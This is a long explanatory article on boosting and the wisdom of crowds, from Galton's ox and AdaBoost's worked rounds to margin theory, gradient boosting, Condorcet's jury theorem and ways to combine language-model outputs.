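# Boosting and the wisdom of crowds: getting strong outputs from weak learners and from language models

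## What weak learners, crowds and boosting are

Boosting is a machine learning technique for building an accurate predictor out of many poor ones. It trains the poor predictors one after another, each on the cases that the earlier ones got wrong, and combines their answers by a vote. The wisdom of crowds is the older and looser idea that the average of many people's rough guesses is often closer to the truth than most of the guesses are. Both ideas interest people who work with large language models, the programs behind chatbots, because anyone can ask such a model the same hard question a hundred times and collect a hundred mediocre answers. However, the two ideas work for different reasons and fail in different situations.

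### Classifiers, learners and edges

The vocabulary comes from classification, the task of sorting things into kinds. *The Boosting Approach to Machine Learning* (Schapire, 2002) illustrates it with an email filter. Someone collects a pile of emails and marks each one as junk or not junk. Each marked email is a training example, and the mark is its label. A program takes the examples and produces a rule for labelling new emails. The rule is a classifier and the program is a learner. The same learner produces a different classifier when it is run on different examples. A crude classifier might call an email junk whenever it contains the phrase "buy now". This rule misses a lot of junk but still beats guessing. Boosting is based on Schapire's observation that rules of this quality are much easier to find than a single accurate one.

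A yes-or-no classifier's edge is how much its accuracy exceeds that of random guessing. A coin flip is right half the time, so a classifier that is right 60% of the time has an edge of 0.1. An ensemble combines the outputs of several classifiers or models into one.

A weak learner is a training procedure that reliably does better than random guessing, even if only slightly. *Optimal Weak to Strong Learning* (Larsen and Ritzert, 2022) defines this formally. For some fixed γ above zero, the learner has at least some fixed chance of producing a classifier with an error of at most 1/2 − γ, for every distribution of the examples and every labelling rule in a given family. A strong learner can make the error arbitrarily small. For any ε and δ above zero, given enough examples, it produces a classifier with an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

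The words "for every distribution" mean that the learner must keep its edge even after someone removes the easy examples or counts each hard one a hundred times. Kearns (1988), in *Thoughts on Hypothesis Boosting*, shows what goes wrong without this requirement. Suppose that 1% of the examples are easy, and that the labels of the other 99% depend on a problem in number theory that cryptographers believe no fast program can solve. A learner can memorise the easy examples and guess the rest at random, which makes it right 50.5% of the time. No efficient method can turn this edge into a good classifier, since reaching even 51% would require progress on the cryptographic problem. The learner has no edge once the easy examples are removed, so it is not a weak learner in the proper sense.

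### Galton's ox

The standard story about crowds comes from a livestock show in Plymouth, where visitors paid sixpence each to guess what an ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing. The statistician Francis Galton borrowed the cards, discarded 13 that were defective or illegible, and ranked the remaining 787 guesses. In 1907 he reported that the median, or middle guess, was 1,207 pounds, while the true weight was 1,198. He preferred the median on democratic grounds, since a majority of the guessers would reject any other figure as too high or too low. When a reader named Hooker asked for the mean, Galton replied that it was 1,197.

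In *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, Wallis (2014) went back to Galton's working papers and found small errors in the published figures. The organiser's letter gives the weight of the ox as 1,197 pounds, which was exactly the mean guess. The median guess, 1,208 pounds, was 11 pounds too high.

Some of this was luck, but less than one might think. The guesses had a standard deviation of about 62 pounds, which is also the typical (root-mean-square) error of a single guess, because their mean equals the true weight. If the guessers erred independently and had no shared tendency to guess high or low, the mean of 787 guesses would usually miss by about 62/√787, or 2.2 pounds. The second condition is the fragile one. If everybody had overestimated the animal by 30 pounds because of its thick coat, the mean would have been about 30 pounds too high, and more guesses would not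 have helped. The result also comes from a single contest, and the Plymouth crowd included butchers and farmers, some of them expert judges of cattle. Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 makes a related argument for yes-or-no votes, under similarly demanding conditions.

### Why a crowd of weak learners is not enough

The question behind boosting came out of cryptography. In *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, Kearns and Valiant wanted to show that some simple kinds of rule are impossible to learn efficiently. They proved that an efficient learner for these rules, even one that did only slightly better than guessing, would break the RSA cryptosystem. They used weak learning mainly to make such impossibility results as strong as possible. But it also raised the question of whether a problem with an efficient weak learner must have an efficient strong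 one, which they left open in the late 1980s.

An obvious way to try to turn a weak learner into a strong one is to make a crowd by running it many times on fresh examples from the same source and letting the resulting classifiers vote. In a December 1988 class project, Kearns showed that this can fail, using an example small enough to follow by hand.

In this example, items have five yes-or-no features, and an item is positive whenever it has feature 1. Each positive item lacks exactly one of the other features: 51% lack feature 2, 24% lack feature 3, 24% lack feature 4, and 1% lack feature 5. The learner starts with a rule that requires all five features. It drops a requirement whenever it sees a positive item that lacks that feature, and it stops as soon as the rule accepts noticeably more than half of the positive items. In about half of the runs, the first positive item lacks feature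 2, so the learner drops that requirement, accepts 51% of positive items, and stops. Nearly all runs end before the learner drops the requirement for feature 5. A vote among the runs therefore rejects every item that lacks feature 5, and the error on positive items stays at 1% or more, however many runs vote.

Kearns needed only that 1%, since it already rules out arbitrary accuracy, but his numbers imply a worse result. No run can stop before it sees an item lacking feature 2, and about two thirds of runs see one before they see an item lacking feature 3. The same is true of feature 4. A large vote therefore also rejects items lacking feature 3 or feature 4, and accepts 51% of the positives, which is no better than its worst member.

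The examples can also be changed between runs. The second run gets only the positive items that the first rule rejected. To get more than half of these right, the learner has to drop two requirements, usually those for features 3 and 4. The items still rejected all lack the same feature, usually feature 5, so the third run drops that requirement at once. None of the three rules accepts a negative item, so accepting every item that at least one of them accepts brings the error to zero after three runs. Kearns proved that this kind of filtering works whenever a learner's mistakes are all in one direction. For mistakes in both directions, he could only propose some algorithms, and he planned to either discredit them or prove one correct.

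Schapire (1990) proved in *The Strength of Weak Learnability* that every problem with an efficient weak learner also has an efficient strong one. His construction combines three classifiers. The weak learner trains the first on ordinary examples. It trains the second on examples filtered so that the first classifier is right on half of them and wrong on the other half. To beat chance on these examples, the learner has to find something the first classifier missed. It trains the third on examples where the first two disagree, and the third classifier decides those cases in the final vote.

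If each of the three has an error of at most *a* on its own examples, the combination has an error of at most 3*a*² − 2*a*³ on the original ones. A bound of 40% falls to 35.2%. Schapire then treats the combination as a new learner and repeats the process, which lowers the bound to 28.4%, 19.7%, 10.1%, 2.8% and 0.24%. All six levels together take up to 3⁶, or 729, runs of the weak learner. AdaBoost, which Freund and Schapire introduced in 1995, is far more practical.

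The formula also gives the probability that at least two of three independent voters are wrong, when each is wrong with probability *a*. Schapire's classifiers are not independent, since each one affects which examples the next one is trained on. But by choosing those examples, he guarantees the accuracy that three independent voters would have had.

Averaging or voting across a crowd cancels errors that differ from one member to the next, but not errors that the members share. Boosting makes the members' errors differ on the cases where the ensemble is still weak. *A Survey on Epistemic (Model) Uncertainty in Supervised Learning* (2021) distinguishes boosting from bagging in the same way. Bagging trains each classifier on a random resample of the same data, which leaves the differences between classifiers to chance, whereas boosting trains each new classifier to focus on the errors of the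 one before.

A boosting algorithm needs the right answers, or labels, for its training examples. Without them it cannot take its second step, because it has no other way to identify which examples the first classifier got wrong. Galton, by contrast, could have worked out his mean before anyone weighed the ox.

### Combining language models

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. From the text so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. Software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. A different draw early on can change everything after it, so twenty runs on one question may give several different answers. A setting called temperature controls how often the software draws a token other than the most likely one. Each complete output is called a candidate. Rewording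 the question or using a different model also produces different candidates. In *Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) count more than 182,000 models in one public library.

The method of using a set of candidates that takes the least computation is voting, which chooses the answer that the most candidates reach. Voting needs answers that a program can compare, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. Another method is to pick a single candidate using a test, a scoring model or a judging model. This can find a correct answer that only one candidate contains, if the test or model can recognise it. A third method, merging, passes all the candidates to a model that writes a new answer from them. Engineers use the term "model merging" for something else, which is blending several models' internal parameters into one model. The method that takes the most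 computation, and the only one that is boosting in the original sense, is to train models in sequence, each on the failures of those before it.

Chen and colleagues sort methods differently, by whether the models are combined before, during or after the answer is written. Their "before" group consists of routers, which send each question to the model most likely to handle it well and so never combine answers. Boosting is rare in their survey. It appears in two of the 20 "during" methods they tabulate.

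### Three baselines

The most lenient way to judge a combination is to compare it with its average member. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) uses this baseline when it defines the effect of diversity for right-or-wrong predictions as the average member's error minus the ensemble's error. By that standard the Plymouth crowd did very well, because its combined guess had no error while a typical guess was off by 62 pounds. The average member is a poor baseline for boosting, since later members train on the errors left by earlier ones and may do badly on ordinary cases.

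A crowd's best member is harder to beat than its average member. One visitor at Plymouth wrote down exactly 1,197 pounds, so the crowd only tied with its best member, though nobody could have known beforehand who that would be. With language models, past test scores often show which one is strongest. An ensemble whose members are accurate, meaning better than chance, and diverse, meaning that they make different errors, doesn't always beat its best member, although *Ensemble Methods in Machine Learning*, crediting Hansen and Salamon, says these conditions are both necessary and sufficient. For example, three classifiers that are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time and err independently meet both conditions, but their majority vote is right 79% of the time, which is above their average of 70% and below the best classifier's 90%.

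The remaining baseline is one model with the same computing budget. Ten candidates cost about ten times as much as one, and the same money could buy an answer from a larger model or longer reasoning from the same model. A panel of five different models should be compared with five samples from the strongest of them, combined in the same way. The cost should include every call, including those that judge or merge the drafts. Otherwise a gain may come from the extra spending alone. Training models in sequence complicates the accounting because users pay for the training once but pay to run the ensemble on every question.

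## Boosting a classifier round by round

AdaBoost, short for "adaptive boosting", is the textbook boosting algorithm. Freund and Schapire published a full analysis of it in 1997. AdaBoost keeps one set of labelled examples and changes how much each example counts, whereas Schapire's 1990 construction filters fresh examples for each new classifier. AdaBoost also adapts to the weak learner's error in each round. Earlier algorithms needed a lower limit on the edge in advance, which Schapire notes in *A Brief Introduction to Boosting* (1999) is very hard to obtain in practice.

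### The procedure

Write the two possible labels as +1 and −1. Given *m* labelled examples, AdaBoost works as follows.

1. Give every example a weight of 1/*m*.
2. Run the weak learner on the weighted examples to get a classifier.
3. Add up the weights of the examples that this classifier gets wrong. The total is its weighted error, *e*.
4. Give the classifier a vote weight of *a* = ½ ln((1 − *e*)/*e*).
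5. Multiply the weight of each wrong example by exp(*a*) and the weight of each right example by exp(−*a*). Then divide all the weights by their new total, so that they again add up to 1.
6. Go back to step 2, and stop after *T* rounds.

Each classifier votes +1 or −1 on a new item, votes are multiplied by the classifiers' vote weights, and the item gets the label with the larger total. A classifier with a weighted error of 50% gets a vote weight of 0, one with an error of 40% gets 0.20, and one with an error of 10% gets 1.10.

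Some weak learners can use the example weights directly. For others, the program draws a new training set, picking each example with a probability equal to its weight. With more than two labels, this simple version of boosting still needs classifiers that are right more than half the time, which can be far above chance.

### Three rounds by hand

Suppose there are ten examples, each with a weight of 0.10, and the first classifier gets three of them wrong. Its weighted error is 0.3 and its vote weight is ½ ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.42. Step 5 multiplies the weights of the three misclassified examples by 1.53 and those of the other seven by 0.65, which brings the total to 0.917. Dividing by this total gives each misclassified example a weight of 0.167 and each of the others 0.071.

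The three wrong examples now hold exactly half of the total weight. This happens in every round because the vote weight formula gives the right and wrong examples equal total weight. As with Schapire's filtering, the classifier AdaBoost just trained is therefore right 50% of the time on the new weights, and the next one must get at least one of those three examples right to beat chance.

Suppose the second classifier gets right all three examples that the first one missed, but misses three others. Those three have a weight of 0.071 each, so its weighted error is 0.214 and its vote weight is 0.65. Suppose the third classifier then misses three of the four examples that neither of the first two missed. Those examples now have very little weight, so its weighted error is only 0.136 and its vote weight is 0.92.

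| Examples | Weight in round 1 | Weight in round 2 | Weight in round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three that classifier 1 misses | 0.100 | 0.167 | 0.106 |
| Three that classifier 2 misses | 0.100 | 0.071 | 0.167 |
| Three that classifier 3 misses | 0.100 | 0.071 | 0.045 |
| One that nobody misses | 0.100 | 0.071 | 0.045 |

Each classifier is right on seven of the ten examples, but the weighted vote is right on all ten because no two classifiers are wrong on the same example and the largest weight, 0.92, is less than the other two combined, 1.07. A majority vote of three independent classifiers, each with 70% accuracy, would be right only 78.4% of the time on average.

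Each new classifier is pushed to differ only from the one in the previous round. In round 3, the examples that classifier 1 misclassifies carry 32% of the weight, so classifier 1 would again be better than chance. The weak learner could return it a second time, which would simply give it more votes.

### Why the training error falls

The training error is the fraction of training examples that the final vote gets wrong. Freund and Schapire gave a short proof that it shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, as long as the weak learner keeps its edge over random guessing.

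Let *f*(*x*) be the sum of all the votes on item *x*, each counted as +*a* or −*a*, and let *y* be the correct label. The product *y f*(*x*) is positive when the vote is right. Let *Z* be the total by which step 5 divides the weights in a given round. After *T* rounds, the repeated multiplications have given each example a weight of

exp(−*y f*(*x*)) / (*m* × *Z*₁ × *Z*₂ × … × *Z*_T).

Since the weights add up to 1, the average of exp(−*y f*(*x*)) over the examples equals the product of all the *Z*s. The exponential is at least 1 for each example that the vote gets wrong, because *y f*(*x*) is zero or negative, and it is positive for the others. The training error is therefore at most *Z*₁ × *Z*₂ × … × *Z*_T.

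In each round, *Z* = *e* exp(*a*) + (1 − *e*) exp(−*a*). The vote weight in step 4 is the value of *a* that minimizes *Z*, and the minimum is 2√(*e*(1 − *e*)). A classifier with edge *g* has error *e* = ½ − *g*, so this minimum equals √(1 − 4*g*²), which is at most exp(−2*g*²) because 1 − *x* ≤ exp(−*x*). If the edge is at least *g* in all *T* rounds, the training error is therefore at most exp(−2*g*²*T*).

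With 1,000 examples, a single mistake gives a training error of 1/1,000, so any error below that must be zero. If the edge is 0.1, the bound falls below 1/1,000 once *T* exceeds ln(1,000)/0.02, or 345.4, so 346 rounds are enough to fit every example. A million examples need only 691 rounds. *Sample-Near-Optimal Agnostic Boosting with Improved Running Time* (2026) also stresses this slow, logarithmic growth. The number of rounds rises much faster as the edge shrinks. With an edge of 0.01, fitting 1,000 examples can take 34,539 rounds.

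These figures are upper limits. In the worked example, the product of the three *Z*s is 0.52, but the vote makes no mistakes. The proof requires only an edge in each round, measured on that round's weights. The errors don't need to be independent.

### Margins

The vote can label every training example correctly and still do badly on new ones. The error on new examples is called the test error. Early theory bounded the test error by the training error plus a term that grows like √(*Td*/*m*), where *d* is the VC dimension of the weak learner's classifiers. The VC dimension measures the classifiers' complexity as the largest number of items they can label in every possible way. Because the added term grows with *T*, the bound suggested that too many rounds would lead to overfitting, in which a classifier learns accidental details of its training data.

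Boosting sometimes overfits, but several early experimenters found that it often did not, even after thousands of rounds. Schapire describes an experiment in which researchers boosted C4.5, a program that builds decision trees, on a letter-recognition data set. A decision tree labels an item by applying a series of tests to its features. The training error reached zero early, but the test error kept falling as the run continued towards 1,000 rounds.

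The usual explanation involves margins. The margin of an example is the share of the vote weight behind the correct label minus the share behind the wrong one. It is 1 if all the classifiers are right, 0 if the vote is tied, and −1 if all of them are wrong. In the worked example, the three examples that classifier 3 misses have a margin of only 0.08. The vote on them was nearly tied, but they count as fully correct in the training error.

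AdaBoost can therefore keep improving after it has fitted every example. Its weights are proportional to exp(−*y f*(*x*)), so later classifiers concentrate on the examples with the smallest margins. On the letter data, the margins continued to grow after the training error had reached zero. In 1998 Schapire and colleagues proved that, for any threshold θ, the test error is at most the fraction of training examples with a margin of θ or less, plus a term of about √(*d*/(*m*θ²)), leaving out logarithmic factors. This bound does not depend on the number of rounds.

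Polling a few of the classifiers at random, instead of counting all their votes, illustrates why large margins help. If an example has a margin of 0.5, then 75% of the vote weight is on the right side, and a random poll of 25 votes gets the example wrong only about 0.3% of the time. With a margin of 0.02, the poll is wrong 46% of the time. Even with thousands of classifiers, a vote with large margins therefore behaves much like a small vote, which has less room to overfit. Larsen and Ritzert use this kind of random sampling in their proofs.

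Margins are also closely related to edges. If, for every weighting of the examples, some available classifier has an edge of at least 0.1, then von Neumann's minimax theorem, a basic result of game theory, implies that some weighted vote has a margin of at least 0.2 on every example. In other words, if every weighting has a classifier that is right on at least 60% of the examples by weight, then some vote puts at least 60% of its weight on correct classifiers for each example. According to *Improved Margin Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers* (Høgsgaard and Larsen, 2025), AdaBoost finds a vote whose smallest margin is at least a constant fraction of this guaranteed margin after a constant multiple of ln(*m*)/*g*² rounds.

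Margins have been less useful for designing better algorithms. Schapire notes that attempts to put the theory to use were "not always successful". But the theory has become much more precise. Høgsgaard and Larsen's bound is close to the best possible for classifiers of a given VC dimension, and *Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers over Finite Hypothesis Sets* (2025) gives the first bound that is the best possible, up to constant factors, when the weak learner chooses from a finite set of classifiers.

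### Gradient boosting

Most boosting used in practice is gradient boosting, which Friedman described in 2001. It trains each new predictor on the errors that remain after the earlier ones, and it can predict numbers as well as labels.

Suppose that four flats cost 100, 120, 200 and 220 thousand euros. The first two are small, and the second and fourth have a balcony. The simplest prediction is the average price, 160, which leaves errors of −60, −40, +40 and +60. A tree with a single split, on size, predicts these errors as −50 for small flats and +50 for large ones. Adding its output to the average gives predictions of 110, 110, 210 and 210, which leaves errors of −10, +10, −10 and +10. A second tree, which splits the flats by whether they have a balcony, removes these errors. In practice, programs usually add only a fraction of each correction, such as a tenth, and train many more trees.

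For squared error, the remaining error on each example shows which way to change the prediction and by how much. For other measures of error, the algorithm instead uses the slope, or gradient, of the measure, which gives the method its name. AdaBoost fits this description too, with exp(−*y f*(*x*)) as its measure of error. The size of the slope at each example is that example's weight before the division in step 5.

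Programs such as XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost made gradient-boosted trees the default choice for tabular data (data in rows and columns, such as customer records or laboratory results). Their main new rivals are tabular foundation models, which are large neural networks trained in advance, often on millions of artificial tables. Given the labelled rows of a new table, such a model predicts the missing labels without further training.

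Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *OmniTabBench*, assembled 3,030 data sets and tested models with default settings. Of the 1,815 data sets small enough for TabPFN, an early foundation model, TabPFN gave the best result on 34.5%, ordinary neural networks on 33.9% and boosted trees on 31.6%. These shares understate TabPFN's lead, because it was a single model, while the networks and the trees were each scored by the best of several. TabPFN also had the best average rank. Boosted trees did best on data with lopsided features, such as incomes with a few huge values. A tree uses only whether a value is above or below a threshold, so how far above doesn't matter. The trees were also much faster than ordinary neural networks, and Jiang and colleagues recommend them as a quick check before building something more complex.

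In *Beyond IID*, Purucker and colleagues (2026) looked for conditions that are harder for foundation models. Across 142 data sets, the foundation models clearly won on 50%, and at least one of them matched the best conventional model on another 20%. They did worse on tables with more than 100,000 rows and on grouped data, where the test rows come from a source absent from the training rows, such as a new hospital. Once the analysis controlled for these two properties, other apparent weaknesses, such as in predicting later events from earlier ones, were no longer statistically significant.

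Newer models have narrowed the remaining gaps. Prior Labs' technical report *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) ranks its model, released in September, first overall on the same benchmark. On tables with up to 100,000 rows, the model matches the best conventional models even on grouped data. Carefully tuned neural networks, rather than boosted trees, still lead on the largest tables. Boosted trees are therefore no longer the most accurate choice by default, but they remain a fast, strong baseline.

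### How much data boosting needs

Larsen and Ritzert settled how many labelled examples it takes to turn a weak learner into a strong one. To reach a test error of ε with probability 1 − δ, the number is, up to a constant factor,

(*d*/*g*² + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

The number of examples needed doubles when the target error is halved and roughly quadruples when the edge is halved. Larsen and Ritzert gave an algorithm that needs no more examples than this. They also proved that, for some weak learners, no algorithm can succeed with fewer, even if it is given every labelling rule that might apply and how often each item occurs.

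AdaBoost does not reach this limit. The best analysis available to Larsen and Ritzert had two extra logarithmic factors, which might have come from the proof rather than the algorithm. In *AdaBoost is not an Optimal Weak to Strong Learner*, Høgsgaard, Larsen and Ritzert (2023) showed that at least one of them comes from the algorithm. For some weak learners, AdaBoost needs about ln(1/ε) times as many examples as an optimal learner.

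Their proof uses an adversarial weak learner, which causes as much error as it can while still meeting the weak-learning requirement. AdaBoost gives every training example some weight in every round, so the weak learner can identify which items are missing from the training set. It returns classifiers that have the required edge on the training examples but are wrong slightly more than half the time on a fixed group of missing items. Because this happens every round, errors accumulate on that group and carry over to the final vote. Real weak learners are not designed to cause errors, so the proof limits what AdaBoost can guarantee but doesn't predict how it will perform on ordinary data.

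The remedy is to train several copies of AdaBoost on different parts of the data and let them vote. A weak learner trained on only part of the data has no information about which examples were left out. For *m* training examples, Larsen and Ritzert's algorithm uses about *m*^0.79 overlapping subsets, or about 57,000 runs of AdaBoost for a million examples. In 2023 Larsen showed that bagging also works, with a number of random resamples that grows only logarithmically with *m*.

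Høgsgaard, Larsen and Mathiasen (2024), in *The Many Faces of Optimal Weak-to-Strong Learning*, found an even simpler method, which splits the data into five parts, runs AdaBoost on each, and takes a majority vote. Its average error is optimal up to a constant factor, but it lacks the high-probability guarantee of the earlier methods. Høgsgaard and Larsen later reduced the five parts to three.

This method takes a majority vote of five boosted classifiers. Since their training runs share no data, they err independently on any given item. If each classifier has a 10% chance of getting an item wrong, the majority has only a 0.86% chance. Voting doesn't help with an item that each classifier has a 50% chance of getting wrong, so the proof also uses AdaBoost's large margins to show that such items are rare.

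In a small set of experiments, Høgsgaard, Larsen and Mathiasen compared these methods using decision stumps, which are trees with a single question. On three large data sets of 130,000 to 500,000 examples each, voting among classifiers trained on separate parts of the data seemed to have an advantage. The two older optimal methods did no better than plain AdaBoost, and sometimes worse. On a medical data set with only 768 patients, splitting the data left too little for each run, and bagging did best. The missing logarithmic factor therefore matters less in practice than having enough data for each run. The researchers suggest trying both methods and choosing the one that does better on examples set aside from training.

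The formula describes the worst case for a given VC dimension, and common weak learners can be easier to boost. *Boosting and the Expressive Power of Simple Weak Learners* (da Cunha, Larsen and Zou, 2026) replaces *d*/*g*² with the largest number of items on which the weak learner would keep its edge however they were labelled. This number depends on the particular set of classifiers. For decision stumps on a fixed number of features, it grows roughly in proportion to 1/*g* as the edge shrinks, so halving a small edge about doubles the data needed instead of quadrupling it. Bagged AdaBoost achieves this improved rate, up to a constant change in the edge, without any information about the set of classifiers.

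### How boosting fails

Boosting commonly fails because the edge disappears. Suppose an item is positive when it has exactly one of two features, and all four combinations are equally common. Any stump can test only one feature, so it is right exactly half the time. AdaBoost gives it a vote weight of zero and makes no progress. The edge can also fade gradually. If it starts at 0.1 and halves in every round, the bound on the training error never falls below 97%. The signs of a fading edge are a weighted error that drifts towards 50%, vote weights that shrink towards zero, and a training error that stops falling. A richer weak learner can fix this. In the two-feature example, a tree that tests one feature and then the other is enough.

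A weak learner can also be too complex for the amount of data. If a tree has a separate branch for every training example, it makes no mistakes in the first round, so AdaBoost has no errors to pass on to a second classifier and the ensemble is just that tree. Training error is then near zero from the start, while test error is much higher. Smaller trees or more data help. Complex learners can still benefit from boosting, though. In experiments Schapire reports, boosting C4.5 generally made it significantly more accurate, while boosted stumps usually did about as well as a single C4.5 tree.

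Wrong labels cause a more persistent problem, because AdaBoost treats them as hard examples. Suppose one of 1,000 examples has the wrong label and every classifier has a weighted error of 40%. As long as the classifiers give the true answer for that example, AdaBoost counts it as a mistake and multiplies its weight by 1.25 in each round. After 27 rounds, the example has 41% of all the weight. The next classifier then has to reproduce the false label, because missing this one example would put its error above 40%. If 5% of the labels are wrong, the same process brings them to 47% of the weight after only ten rounds.

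Contradictory labels can rule out a weak learner. Suppose the same item appears twice with opposite labels, and each copy carries half of the weight. Every classifier is then correct on exactly half of the weight, so none has an edge on this weighting, and the bound on the training error no longer applies.

Long and Servedio proved in 2008 that random label errors can cause a large family of boosting algorithms, including AdaBoost, to fail. These algorithms all gradually reduce a convex measure of error, one whose graph curves upwards like a bowl. For each such algorithm and any nonzero rate of random label flips, there is a data set that the algorithm learns well from clean labels but classifies no better than chance after the flips. Stopping the training early does not prevent this in the worst case.

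A simple remedy is to look at the examples with the most weight. In an experiment on handwritten digits that Schapire describes, many of these were mislabelled or very ambiguous. A person can correct or remove them, though removing every heavy example would also discard difficult ones with correct labels. Another remedy is a measure of error that limits how large the weights can grow. Under the logistic measure, for instance, an example's weight is 1/(1 + exp(*y f*(*x*))) before the weights are scaled to add up to 1, so it never exceeds 1. This reduces the influence of a wrong label, but the logistic measure is also convex, so Long and Servedio's result still applies. They point out that some boosting algorithms outside the family can provably cope with random label errors. These algorithms arrange their classifiers in a branching structure instead of adding up votes.

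Agnostic boosting drops the assumption that some rule fits all the labels. The goal is an error close to that of the best rule in a chosen set, even if that rule is wrong on many examples. *Revisiting Agnostic Boosting* (2025) gives an algorithm that works with any non-trivial weak learner and needs less data than earlier methods under fairly general assumptions. It left open whether a fast algorithm could work with about as little data. In January 2026, *Sample-Near-Optimal Agnostic Boosting with Improved Running Time* presented a faster method that uses close to the smallest possible amount of data.

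## Predicting whether a vote will beat its members

Boosting can guarantee a low training error because it uses labels to focus each new classifier on the cases that the ensemble still gets wrong. A plain vote combines its members without this guidance, and whether it beats them depends on how often they are right and how much their errors overlap. It is often possible to calculate in advance whether the vote will do better.

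### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet's theorem of 1785 concerns a group that chooses by majority vote between two answers, one of them correct. It assumes that every voter has the same probability *p*, above one half, of choosing the correct answer, and that the voters err independently. Under these assumptions, a larger group is more likely to be right than a smaller one (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties), and its probability of being right approaches 1 as it grows.

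Suppose each of three voters is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. The probability that all three are right is 0.6³, or 0.216, and the probability that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time. With 11 voters the figure is about 75%, and with 101 it is about 98%.

To see why accuracy keeps rising, let *N* people vote, where *N* is odd, and then add two more. The newcomers can change the result only if the first *N* votes split by a margin of one. If the correct answer is one vote behind, both newcomers must be right to rescue it. If it is one vote ahead, both must be wrong to defeat it. Subtracting the probability of the second event from that of the first gives the change in the majority's accuracy:

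*C* × (*p*(1 − *p*))^((*N*+1)/2) × (2*p* − 1),

where *C* is the number of ways to choose which (*N* − 1)/2 voters are on the losing side. For a single voter with 60% accuracy, the change is 1 × 0.24 × 0.2, or 0.048, which is the step from 60% to 64.8%.

Only the last factor can be negative, and it is negative whenever *p* is below one half. Adding voters then makes the majority less accurate, so the best jury is one person. If each voter is right 40% of the time, the majority is right 35.2% of the time with three voters, about 25% with 11, and about 2% with 101.

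When voters are only slightly better than chance, a majority vote needs many of them to be reliable. If each voter is right 51% of the time, the majority of 101 voters is right only 58% of the time, and reaching 98% takes about 10,000 voters. Cutting the voters' edge over chance to a tenth multiplies the number needed by a hundred, and the number of rounds in AdaBoost's guarantee grows at the same rate.

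When the voters differ in accuracy, a simple majority can do worse than its best member, as with the independent classifiers that were right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time. A weighted vote avoids this. If the voters err independently and both answers are equally likely beforehand, the best rule gives a voter with accuracy *p* a weight of ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), twice AdaBoost's vote weight. The three classifiers get weights of 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41, so the first always outvotes the other two and the ensemble is right 90% of the time. Setting these weights requires estimating each voter's accuracy, which usually means checking past answers against the truth.

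### Easy and hard questions

Voters who answer a trick question without consulting each other may still make the same mistake, because each is more likely to be wrong than right. The table below compares three sets of questions. In each, a single voter is right 60% of the time overall, and the voters err independently on any given question.

| Accuracy of each voter | 1 voter | 3 voters | 11 voters | 101 voters |
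|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% on every question | 60% | 65% | 75% | 98% |
| 70% on four fifths of questions, 20% on the rest | 60% | 65% | 74% | 80% |
| 80% on half of questions, 40% on the rest | 60% | 62% | 62% | 51% |

On the second set, the vote's accuracy approaches 80%, the share of questions that most voters get right, and adding more voters can't raise it past that. On the third set, accuracy peaks at 63% with five voters and then declines, because a large crowd's vote is wrong on nearly all of the harder half. With 101 voters, the vote is less accurate on this set than a single voter picked at random.

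The accuracy of a large vote depends on the share of questions on which the correct answer is the most popular one. An average member accuracy above one half is therefore not enough to justify a large vote. With more than two possible answers, a plurality vote can succeed even if most voters are wrong, as long as their wrong answers are scattered.

### Averaging numerical guesses

When a crowd averages its members' numerical guesses, its squared error equals the members' average squared error minus the spread of their guesses, measured as the average squared distance from their mean. This rule is exact and doesn't assume that the guesses are independent. Krogh and Vedelsby derived it for neural networks in the 1990s, in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, and the social scientist Scott Page later popularised it as the diversity prediction theorem.

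The proof takes a few lines. Let *t* be the true value, *x* one member's guess, and *c* the mean of all the guesses. The member's error is

*x* − *t* = (*x* − *c*) + (*c* − *t*).

Squaring both sides gives

(*x* − *t*)² = (*x* − *c*)² + (*c* − *t*)² + 2(*x* − *c*)(*c* − *t*).

Averaging over the members makes the last term vanish, because the distances *x* − *c* above the mean cancel those below it. The average squared error is therefore the spread plus (*c* − *t*)², and subtracting the spread from both sides gives the identity.

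Suppose the true value is 100 and three people guess 80, 100 and 150. Their squared errors are 400, 0 and 2,500, which average 966.7. The mean guess is 110, and the squared distances from it are 900, 100 and 1,600, so the spread, which is their average, is 866.7. The average squared error minus the spread is 100, which is the square of the crowd's error of 10.

Since the spread can't be negative, the mean is never worse than the average member, and it is better whenever any two guesses differ. It can still be worse than the best member, as it is here, where the second person was exactly right.

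More disagreement improves a crowd's guess only if the members' own errors don't increase by the same amount. If the guesses were 30, 100 and 200, the spread would be 4,866.7 and the members' average squared error 4,966.7, so the crowd would still be off by 10. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* makes this point about machine learning, where many methods try to maximise diversity without accounting for the individual errors that can come with it.

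Anyone can measure the spread without knowing the right answer. The average squared error is always at least as large as the spread, so strong disagreement proves that some members are badly wrong, but members that agree may all share an error. Krogh and Vedelsby used disagreement to choose which examples to label. They trained five neural networks to reproduce a simple curve and, at each step, added the example on which the networks disagreed most, out of 800 random ones. The ensemble learned the curve significantly better than from examples added at random.

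The rule covers only squared error and the ordinary mean, although, as *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* notes, people often cite it to explain why all ensembles work. Neither the median nor a majority vote has the same guarantee. If three people guess 60, two guess 100, and the truth is 100, the median has a squared error of 1,600, while the average member's is 960. If only one of three voters is right, the average voter's error rate is 67% but the majority's is 100%, so disagreement makes the vote worse than its average member. Disagreement helps a majority vote only when the dissenters are wrong.

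Even where the guarantee applies, a mean that beats the average squared error may be a poor estimate. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked students in Zurich to estimate Switzerland's population density, which was 184 people per square kilometre. The mean of their first guesses was 2,644. A few enormous guesses raised the mean and raised the average squared error even more, so the identity held although the mean was useless. Across six questions, the mean was closer to the truth than an individual's first guess in only 21.3% of cases.

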